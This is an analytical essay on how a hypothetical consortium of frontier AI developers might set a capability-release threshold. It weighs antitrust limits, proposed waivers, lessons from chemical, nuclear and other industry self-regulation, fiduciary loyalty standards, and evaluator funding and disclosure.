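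The example consortium's threshold lies between these cases. Members can still compete on price and quality, and can sell any model that scores 50 or less, so a judge might well treat the threshold as a product standard and apply the rule of reason. It would be easier to defend than a cap on computing power or general ability, because it is tied to a specific danger. But the threshold also determines which models reach the market, and the three members might control most of it. A court would have to consider whether they could have reduced the danger with a narrower rule.

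Antitrust law also complicates a fiduciary-like duty to disclose what each possible threshold would cost the three companies. That information would include launch dates and expected revenue, which competitors should be especially careful not to share with one another. The companies could probably avoid the conflict by giving the figures to an independent person who reported only that a member had a stake in the vote.

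The Mondaq analysis notes that each company can still choose to slow its own models, so antitrust law does not excuse a company that owes a moral duty not to release something dangerous. The law affects the joint promises that were supposed to make such restraint feasible for competing companies. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its individual commitment to pause.

### The dispute over a waiver

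On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, and that governments, including undemocratic ones, eventually do the same. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, as the lawyer Evan Miller (2026) describes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

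Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected three days later. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations would keep out challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion. Lina Khan, his predecessor from the other party and a critic of big technology companies, also opposed special treatment and argued that existing law could deal with dangerous products.

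Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the division, likewise suggested existing law was flexible enough. He offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the companies' request "a ruse". Some legislators were more sympathetic. Ashley Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they tried to write an exemption into law.

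Part of the disagreement is about what the companies wanted. Fladgate describes a narrow waiver for coordinating on safety standards, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Kanter's answer is convincing for work on safety standards, most of which is probably legal already, but it does not help with a slowdown, which antitrust law may well prohibit. Someone who thinks a slowdown is necessary to prevent a catastrophe still needs a change in the law or a government order to slow down.

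Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable too, since the largest developers would gain from a rule that smaller ones could not afford to follow. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share this worry. The worry is a reason to restrict what a waiver covers, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

Most of the experts who responded to the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The department can change these letters quickly when technology changes. But the letters do not bind private claimants, so a small developer could still sue for triple damages if the consortium had kept its model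 off the market.

### Duties in return for a waiver

Congress has already offered standard-setters a bargain of this kind. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and private claimants cannot collect triple damages from them if they have notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of their work. To qualify, a body must have procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus (Baron and Larouche 2019, *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*).

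The example consortium would not qualify, because it is closed to outsiders and has no appeals process. Even if it reformed itself, the Act would protect the organisation but not the three companies that take part in it.

Courts have not settled how much balance the Act requires. In *NSS Labs v. Symantec*, a firm that tested security software sued a body that set standards for such tests, along with two software companies that belonged to it. The Justice Department told the court that a body without a balance of interests should not get the Act's protection. In August 2019 the court dismissed the claims without deciding that point. It found that the standard was voluntary and had plausible benefits, and that NSS Labs had not shown it had lost access to a market. An auditor whom the planned Standards Authority refused to accredit might bring a similar claim, and would have a better case if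 developers hired only accredited auditors.

An AI waiver could require more than fair procedure. Congress might let developers agree to delay dangerous models only if they used this freedom for public safety and gave a federal agency their reasons for each decision. The waiver could also expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. Such a waiver would supply part of the handover that the example consortium lacks under Frankel's theory, because competition gives the public some protection against powerful companies, and a legislature that suspended competition for safety would be entrusting that protection to the developers. Congress could do this only on behalf of its own citizens, however, and an American waiver would not stop the European Commission from investigating the same agreement.

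Developers might not accept the bargain. If most joint safety work is already legal, they need an antitrust waiver only to slow down together, and a company that doesn't want to slow down could refuse the terms and then blame antitrust law. The opposite danger, as with the "grand bargain" over personal data, is that Congress would settle for a vague duty.

It would also be hard to penalise members for setting the threshold too high to protect their launches, which is the breach that matters most to non-members. Members who used the waiver to shut out a rival could lose it and face triple damages, a serious deterrent. Members who set the threshold too high would have little to fear from losing the waiver, because a threshold that delays nobody's model hardly restrains trade and barely needs one. The 2004 Act has the same gap. It makes a body that neglects its duty of balance easier for competitors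 to sue, but gives no new claim to someone injured because the body's standard was too weak. Congress would have to add a separate penalty for setting a lax threshold out of self-interest, and make it apply even when no competitor had lost a sale.

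## How well have industries protected the public when they set their own safety rules?

Congress would have less reason to penalise lax thresholds if industries reliably protected the public without a legal duty to do so. American chemical companies that joined a safety programme cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. American nuclear power companies, however, seem to have become much safer after they set up a body to inspect their plants. The reasons for this difference matter for AI because frontier developers share only some of the nuclear companies' incentives.

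### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

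The codes contained more than 100 practices but no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, so in principle it might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

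*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, improved its members' behaviour without penalties to enforce it. Some scholars expected embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and shared know-how to bring improvement. Many economists expected polluters to join for appearances and then do little. The study followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of certain chemicals. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in the same branch of the industry.

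Chemical companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly than other companies. A second model, which compared each company with its own earlier record, showed no significant difference, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. There was no sign in either model that membership helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 improvement sped up among non-members rather than members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

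Companies chose whether to join, so comparisons like this one can mislead in either direction. The programme will look worse than it was if the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, and better if companies that were already cleaning up joined for the publicity. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to solve this problem by using local pressure on each company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

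Their published results cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and are less favourable to the programme than the earlier ones. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The method assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one of its plants to another, which may not always be true.

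### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted the 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after allowing for the kinds of companies that joined, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

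This estimate is fragile. It met only the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. It implies that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar plants elsewhere, the benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

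Still, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran plausibly explain why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion hurts a company's own workers and raises its insurance and liability costs, and managers can often prevent one by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

If that is right, self-regulation protects outsiders mainly from harms that the company would also suffer. A developer has strong reasons to stop a model from breaking into the developer's computers, but weaker reasons to delay a model that might help a stranger make a pathogen, especially if investigators might never trace the pathogen to the model. The example consortium's threshold concerns the second kind of harm.

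### What outside certification added

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers compare members with other companies before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. The same researchers had reported a fall in emissions in a preliminary draft. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

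Certification may still have had a modest benefit that data this noisy could miss. But an outside auditor can only check a company against the standard the company has agreed to. If the standard requires a waste reduction plan but sets no target, a plant can pass the audit without getting any cleaner. The auditors that the White House accord calls for will have a similar problem until its signatories agree on common standards.

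King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the result and can find out how each company actually performs. They could do their study only because American law required factories to report their emissions. Nobody could run the same test on AI developers, because there is no comparable public record of how dangerous each company's models are.

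### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened every American nuclear company. The companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant operators to inspect nuclear plants. Rees (1994) drew on well over one hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*. He found appalling safety practices before the accident and a surprisingly successful system of self-regulation after it. The companies were hostages of each other because a second serious accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry.

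Chemical companies shared a bad reputation too, so a shared reputation cannot be the whole explanation. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that there were fewer nuclear companies and that government regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut a plant down, and Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant, and in one of the two cases ordered it shut down.

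Financial pressure strengthened the arrangement. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies help pay for one another's accidents. The blogger Jack Devanney, who much prefers INPO's inspectors to the government's, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership was voluntary in theory, but a company that refused inspection could hardly have stayed in business.

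Some critics doubt that the regulator was as strict as this account requires. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes a senior commission official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In the autumn of 2001, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, commission inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio prepared an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held off issuing it, partly to protect the plant's finances. The following February, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel vessel.

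Davis-Besse weakens the case for both safeguards, because neither INPO's visits nor the regulator stopped the corrosion in time. It also shows why INPO's success is hard to measure, since a count of major accidents would leave out this near-disaster. And because nearly every nuclear company joined at about the same time, researchers can't compare members with similar American plants that stayed outside. Better equipment, stricter government rules or fear after Three Mile Island could explain some of the improvement that Rees attributes to INPO.

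The same difficulty would be worse for AI. If a consortium's threshold halved the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would rise from about 82 per cent to 90 per cent. A decade without an epidemic would therefore give the public very little evidence about whether the threshold worked.

### Drilling for oil under two systems

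Offshore drilling allows a rough comparison of regulators, because many of the same companies work in both American and European waters. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 explosion and spill, reported that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The commission attributed the gap to safety culture and regulation, though differences in weather or equipment might explain part of it.

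In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute was the oil industry's main lobbyist and also wrote many of its safety standards, which the federal government often copied into its own rules. People in the industry told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill that these standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. For years the institute opposed requiring every company to have a complete safety management system, although many of the same companies already worked under such systems in the North Sea.

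The commission recommended that the industry create a body like INPO. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Greg Morse's summary of the findings for the British rail industry, stresses that the commission wanted such a body to supplement government regulation, not replace it.

A government that relies on an industry's own standards can make things worse, because if those standards are weak, the government's will be too. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI goes ahead, its founders could at least keep it separate from their lobbying. It would still not be independent of them, but its staff would not have to defend a strict threshold while also arguing against a strict law.

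### When private standards are stricter than public ones

Government standards are not always better. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared four pairs of American standards. In each pair, a private body had written one standard and a federal agency had written the other, for roughly the same hazard. He interviewed 72 people and read the records of each standard's development. Reliable figures on costs and benefits did not exist, so he tried only to identify the clearly bad standards. He counted a standard as reasonable if there was credible evidence that it did more than trivial good at a cost not far out of proportion to that good.

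| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions in grain elevators | Too lax | Reasonable |
| Woodstoves | Reasonable | Too strict |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Fires on aircraft | Too strict | Too strict |

Grain elevators are the most worrying case. Explosions in the American grain industry killed 146 people between 1976 and 1987. Grain dust fuels these explosions, and a layer a hundredth of an inch thick can spread a small one through a whole building. But the private standard concentrated on preventing sparks and did almost nothing about dust, because elevator operators did not want to pay to control it. The government's standard did deal with dust, though the agency took almost ten years to write it. The private body had published its first standard more than fifty years before the agency considered one.

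The same private body, the National Fire Protection Association, wrote the overly strict standard for aircraft, apparently with little regard to cost. Cheit attributes this strictness partly to engineers, who often care more about doing a job properly than about their employers' costs. Fear of lawsuits and the hope of preventing a government rule can also make private bodies more cautious. But Cheit thinks liability law also made them reluctant to deal with consumers' misuse of products, which is a bad sign for a threshold meant solely to limit misuse.

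Cheit's research is less encouraging for an AI consortium than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, he wanted to see private bodies at their best, so he left out standards written by trade associations, which he considered the least likely to serve the public. The example consortium, in which only the three developers vote, looks more like the groups he excluded. Second, the private bodies he studied had some help from the government. After a federal agency proposed its own rule on woodstoves, the share of stoves with private certification rose sharply, and the private standard for gas heaters improved under similar pressure.

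Even in these relatively good organisations, consumers had little influence. An engineer from Consumers Union, which tests products for buyers, told Cheit that he had often cast the only negative vote at a meeting, "and that is the end of it".

### Giving votes to buyers and critics

Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar, is more optimistic about private standards because he has studied ones that powerful customers impose on their suppliers. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing large numbers of dolphins. StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, worked out a dolphin-safe standard with an environmental group and refused to buy tuna that didn't meet it. Its two main competitors followed almost at once. Maurer (2017) reports in *The New Self-Governance* that the number of dolphins killed each year fell from 80,000 to 3,000 by 2007.

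Maurer's explanation is that a supplier with high fixed costs and thin profit margins accepts a large customer's standard because it cannot afford to lose that customer. Once enough large customers insist on a standard, the rest buy too little to keep even one supplier that ignores it in business. The large customers are strict because they fear losing shoppers, who can change brands overnight. Maurer calls these shoppers a "shadow electorate".

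Large companies also have reasons to share their power. Suppliers know which rules are practical, and shoppers are more likely to believe a claim that an environmental group has endorsed. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its voters into six chambers that must each approve a decision, and timber producers are always in the minority. A critic with a vote can also threaten to leave, which would undermine the standard's credibility. Maurer infers that when a respected environmental group stays, the environment is probably benefiting. That is reasonable, though a group might also stay for the prestige or because it has no better alternative.

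A vote on safety rules is more valuable to outsiders than an invitation to comment. A seven-year member of the chemical association's Public Advisory Panel writes in *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation benefited the public somewhat, but not nearly enough. The association later abolished the panel. Maurer accepts that companies can also take votes away, but doing so would be harder to hide and would probably lose them their partners' endorsement.

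One of Maurer's cases closely resembles the example consortium. By 2005 scientists had used artificial DNA to make the polio and 1918 influenza viruses, and companies that sold such DNA worried that terrorists would order it. In 2007 a small German trade association began work on a standard that would have biologists with doctorates spend up to two hours checking some orders. An American group proposed a cheaper automated check. The German companies adopted their stricter rule in the autumn of 2009, at a meeting attended by AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers. AstraZeneca wanted suppliers to regulate themselves but did not tell them how. Two large Chinese companies soon joined, and the big American companies announced their own rule, which was just as strict in substance.

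Competition between two private standards had made companies more careful. Then the US government, after heavy lobbying by the American companies, published voluntary guidelines that required only the automated check. This weak official standard removed the companies' reason to go further. Many executives argued they were already doing more than the government wanted, and the industry's work on further standards largely stopped.

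In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, Maurer writes that self-regulation seems to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins. Frontier developers have high fixed costs, but they are among the largest companies in the world, and many of their customers are small. A government or a group of large banks and hospitals might still do as StarKist did and refuse to buy from any developer that releases models scoring above 30.

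Even then, a developer could escape buyers' pressure more easily than a fishing fleet could. Suppliers applied the dolphin-safe rule to everything because running two sets of facilities cost too much. A developer can sell a hospital a model with strict safeguards and offer other customers a looser one at little extra cost. Buyers would therefore have to make demands about everything the developer releases, not only the model they use. Shoppers did something similar for the dolphins, but they had seen the dead animals in the news, whereas a threshold set 20 points too high would cause no visible harm until somebody exploited it.

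### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

AI developers partly share a reputation, so a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, and the rush of joint statements in 2026 fits that pattern. But AI developers also compete by presenting themselves as safer than their rivals, which nuclear companies had little reason to do. A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to improve their image as well as their safety. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem without fixing it.

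Frontier AI developers could inspect each other, and they may be the only organizations with staff who know exactly where to look. The stress tests that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating would be a start. However, INPO's inspectors visited companies that were not competing for the same customers. An AI developer would be showing its unreleased models to a direct competitor, which could profit if a bad report delayed their launch. Antitrust law would also limit what the two companies could tell each other about their plans. Inspectors who worked for a separate body and held no shares in any developer would avoid some of these problems.

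Insurance is the weakest of the four supports. No law like the Price-Anderson Act makes frontier developers pay for one another's accidents, so a developer whose rival neglects safety risks some embarrassment but would not have to help pay for an accident. Insurers could still require developers to meet a common standard before covering them, but they have hardly any past disasters from which to calculate premiums. The largest companies may also be rich enough to go without insurance for all but the worst accidents, and those could cost more than any insurer could pay.

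No regulator enforces a consortium's threshold. Neither the planned Standards Authority nor the White House accord has a federal enforcer, and California's penalties apply only when a developer breaks its own framework. If a member of the example consortium insisted on releasing a model that scores 55, the consortium would have no regulator to turn to, whereas INPO could go to an agency with the power to close a plant.

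The largest difference is that nuclear companies could bring practically every American plant into their system. AI developers cannot include all their rivals, because some are in other countries and others publish open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download and run. Restricted work may therefore move outside the system, as it does in forestry. Private standards cover about 10 per cent of the world's forests, and when they take land out of production, loggers usually cut uncertified timber somewhere else. Maurer thinks the standards still do some good, since the replacement land is rarely more fragile than the land they protect. The same reasoning does not apply to the threshold, because a person who wants to make a pathogen needs only one capable model.

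If a company outside the consortium publishes an open-weight model that scores 55, neither peer pressure, nor an insurer, nor a regulator with the power to close a power station can remove every copy. The three members' restraint would have protected non-members only until the outsider caught up. That delay could still be valuable if governments and hospitals used it to prepare. After the release, though, the members would have a commercial reason and a respectable argument for raising their own threshold, and a duty of loyalty that bound only them would not apply to the company that had released the model.

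## What would a duty to the public require of a consortium?

If an outsider releases a model that scores 55, the three members of the example consortium must decide whether to keep their threshold at 50, who should vote, and what to tell the hospitals that relied on it. A duty to the public could govern those decisions, but how much it would require depends largely on what loyalty means for companies that also have a lawful interest in selling their models.

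### Three measures of loyalty

Theorists agree that loyalty is fundamental to fiduciary relationships, but they disagree about what it requires at a minimum (Gold 2013, *The Loyalties of Fiduciary Law*). Some think a fiduciary must at least avoid conflicts of interest, while others think she must do what she believes is best for the beneficiary. Miller (2021) describes three standards that the law applies to different kinds of fiduciary in *The Morality of Fiduciary Law*.

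Under the sole-interest standard, a fiduciary must avoid every unauthorised conflict of interest. The trustee who buys the grandchildren's house breaches this standard, whatever she pays. Under the best-interest standard, loyalty depends on how the fiduciary's conduct affects the beneficiary, so a purchase that left the grandchildren better off might be loyal. The solidarity standard applies to fiduciaries with an authorised stake in the task, such as a partner who shares in a small firm's profits. They may consider their own interests, but they must stay loyal to the others in the venture.

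The sole-interest standard would disqualify every voter in the example consortium. The best-interest standard would let them vote, but outsiders would struggle to check whether they had met it, because a bad threshold may do no visible harm for years. Solidarity looks more suitable, since nobody expects the developers to give up making money.

*Stakeholder Fiduciaries* (Criddle, 2020) describes the freedom this standard gives a fiduciary who is also a beneficiary. She may keep a fair share of the profits from her position, even from a deal in which she had a conflict of interest. In collective decisions, she may vote purely in her own interests, provided she does not use her votes to dominate the other beneficiaries or undermine the purpose of the relationship. American courts also let her decide how much time and effort a decision deserves, because she will suffer too if she gets it wrong.

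Neither freedom is easy to justify for the consortium. In a partnership the other partners can usually vote, but non-members of the consortium cannot, so three selfish votes for 50 settle the matter for everyone, which looks very much like domination. The developers would also suffer only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so their own stake does little to ensure that they take care. Solidarity would suit a consortium much better if non-members had enough votes to block a decision.

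Different standards could apply to different participants. People with no stake in any developer could estimate the danger and choose the threshold, which would allow them to meet the sole-interest standard. Within the limits of solidarity, developers could supply evidence, propose thresholds and argue openly that a delay would cost them too much. They would not have the final say over the threshold.

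### What a stricter threshold is worth

Suppose that lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 would cost the three members $600 million in profit over the next year. The chance that year of an epidemic that does $50 billion of harm would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, so the expected gain is 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion. The members would bear a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business for example, so they would receive $100 million of the expected gain and non-members would receive $900 million.

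Members who think only of themselves will reject 30, because they would pay $600 million to gain $100 million. They would accept it only if they bore more than 60 per cent of the harm. Someone who counts everyone's interests equally will accept it, because the total gain exceeds the cost by $400 million. Someone loyal only to non-members will also accept it, because non-members gain $900 million and, so far, pay nothing.

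If the cost to members rises to $1.5 billion, equal weighing and exclusive loyalty lead to different choices. Adopting 30 would now leave the world as a whole $500 million worse off, but non-members would still gain $900 million. Exclusive loyalty would favour 30 even if it cost the members $15 billion, which is hard to defend. Miller argues that people outside a fiduciary relationship have a moral interest in the fiduciary respecting their rights and reasonable expectations, and that blinkered loyalty to the beneficiary may harm them. If the beneficiary is the public, the developers' stockholders are the most obvious people who would need that protection.

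Non-members also lose from a stricter threshold, because useful models reach them later. Suppose the stricter threshold again costs members $600 million, and that patients and other users lose $500 million in benefits beyond the price they would have paid. A threshold of 30 is now narrowly unjustified under equal weighing, but still justified under exclusive loyalty. If users lose $1 billion, even someone who cares only about non-members should vote for 50.

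| Cost to members | Users' loss from later access | Members' interests only | Everyone's interests equally | Non-members' interests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600m | None | Reject 30 (−$500m) | Accept 30 (+$400m) | Accept 30 (+$900m) |
| $1.5bn | None | Reject 30 (−$1.4bn) | Reject 30 (−$500m) | Accept 30 (+$900m) |
| $600m | $500m | Reject 30 (−$500m) | Reject 30 (−$100m) | Accept 30 (+$400m) |
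| $600m | $1bn | Reject 30 (−$500m) | Reject 30 (−$600m) | Reject 30 (−$100m) |

The last column fits both the sole-interest and best-interest standards, because each treats non-members as the only beneficiaries. A demanding version of solidarity is closer to equal weighing. In the bottom row, a selfish voter and a loyal one choose the same threshold, so a vote for 50 does not prove disloyalty.

Real estimates of this kind would be little better than informed guesses, and small changes in them can change the decision. In the top row, equal weighing favours 30 over 50 only if 30 cuts the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 1.2 percentage points. A member that wanted to keep 50 could argue that the reduction was one point instead of two, and would not have to vote against the evidence. The people who supply the estimates therefore have much of the power over the decision, even if they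 never vote.

Adding up costs and benefits in dollars also hides a disagreement about values. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes this and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. The poll does not show how many would still want a pause that delayed their own medical treatment. But Austin's objection is sound, because developers have no special expertise in deciding how much risk of an epidemic an earlier medicine is worth.

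### Conflicts, money and votes

Loyalty would start with a register of interests. Each delegate would declare her shares, any pay that depends on a launch, and any model whose release a vote could affect. To comply with antitrust law, she would give the commercial details to an independent official, not to her competitors. A company with a model near the proposed limits would not vote on them. According to *Conflict, Profit, Bias, Misuse of Power* (2020), conflict-of-interest rules bind many public office-holders as well as private fiduciaries, and can build trust in people who govern, whether or not the relationship began with trust.

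If all three companies had to abstain, nobody would be left to vote, so the consortium would need to appoint substitutes before the conflict arose.

Funding is a less visible source of bias. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) responded to Hassabis's plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators with the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate them before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose dividing the work by who pays for it. Only neutral funders would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. RAND, for instance, could contribute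 expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology in civil rights.

This division suits the problem of the 1.2 percentage points, because people who estimate the benefit of a stricter threshold have less reason to favour the convenient figure if they are not paid by developers. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. They exclude every dollar that an AI company generates, which, taken literally, would rule out even the taxes it pays. A government grant is the obvious alternative, but a government that wants its own companies to win the AI race could also apply pressure.

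The developers could still influence the specifications indirectly through the tools they pay for. If they paid only for a tool that scores written answers, the people writing the specification would have no ready way to set a limit on a model's ability to coach someone through laboratory work. The neutral fund would probably have to pay for some tools too.

Evaluators also need access to the models. Companies now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of both funding and access, including to unreleased internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. That would make it harder to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding, at least until the agreement came up for renewal.

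They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, but do not specify how many seats or how much voting power. If two outsiders join three developers, the developers can win every contested vote by three to two. On a panel of nine, with three developers, two governments, two public interest groups and two independent scientists, the developers would need two more votes to raise the threshold.

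Public representatives might not stay independent even if they hold a majority of a consortium's board. They hold most of the seats at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, yet Nguyen and colleagues describe a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which those representatives acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result. An official who hopes to work for a developer may begin to think like a developer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators, so that testing models is a profession rather than a route to a job at a frontier company.

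Outsiders need time to take part as well as votes. *You Can Help*, a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, encourages consumers to join the groups that write product standards, and describes a balanced process as one in which a broad range of people have meaningful involvement and no single interest dominates. Standards organisations often waive membership fees for consumers who ask, and most groups meet only two to four times a year. If tests for AI models changed every quarter, the work would be much greater, so a charity's delegate would need a salary, presumably from the neutral fund.

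Balancing seats among developers, governments and advocacy groups does not make any delegate loyal to the public. A government may want its own hospitals to get a model early, and a privacy group may know little about pathogens. With enough seats between them, governments and advocacy groups can block the developers' proposals, but they might also trade votes with the developers. The charter could tell every delegate to vote in the public's interest rather than her appointer's, though a government's delegate would find it hard to ignore her own ministers.

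### Evidence that outsiders can check

A duty of care would apply even to a panel with no conflicts. Its staff would have to try hard to draw out what each model can do, keep a record of the evidence, and let someone outside the three companies repeat some of the tests. They would also have to allow for error. If scores can be off by five points in either direction, a model that scores 48 may have a true score of 53, so careful members would hold back any model that scores above 45.

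A threshold can also change what developers aim for. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) warns that when a numerical limit is expensive to meet, companies feel pressure to get as close to it as they can. If the limit were 50, a developer might retrain a model until its score fell from 52 to 49 without making it much safer. Auditors who saw only the final score would miss this. Manheim and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole process, including the training data, the company's governance and whether staff can raise concerns. They compare AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot judge safety from the finished product alone.

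They propose a permanent board that would write and keep revising the standards for AI audits, much as accounting boards do for company accounts. Developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI would all take part in its work. American lawmakers are already moving in this direction. In September 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*.

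The audit board would do more to meet a duty of care than a duty of loyalty. Manheim and colleagues leave its funding and governance to a coalition that would include the developers, and they accept that the board alone would not prevent an industry from capturing its regulators. The neutral funding that Nguyen and colleagues propose would address part of this problem. It is also unclear whether the board would choose a threshold itself. Manheim and colleagues want audits to establish facts and lawmakers to set requirements, but they also want standard-setters to define tests that a model must pass before release.

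### What the consortium would have to publish

Non-members cannot judge a threshold from the number alone. A duty of candour would require the consortium to publish its reasons, the estimates behind them, how each delegate voted and what any dissenter thought. If a hospital read that the staff considered 30 safer than 50, it might run its own checks on a model that scored 45. The members would also find it harder to pretend that the evidence pointed only to 50.

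The consortium should not publish the test questions, because attackers and developers could exploit them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing the ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the developer, and classifying details about dangerous abilities. They would set these levels of disclosure before anyone found anything alarming, because governments tend to classify more and more without defined limits.

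Companies will usually want to fix a problem quietly. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should report a serious failure even if the company corrects it before release, because the company had still built an unsafe system and other developers could learn from its mistake. They would also make the auditors' confidentiality agreements public, so readers know what an auditor may not tell them. A company with a good safety culture should have records of problems its own staff found, so an auditor who sees none has reason to worry.

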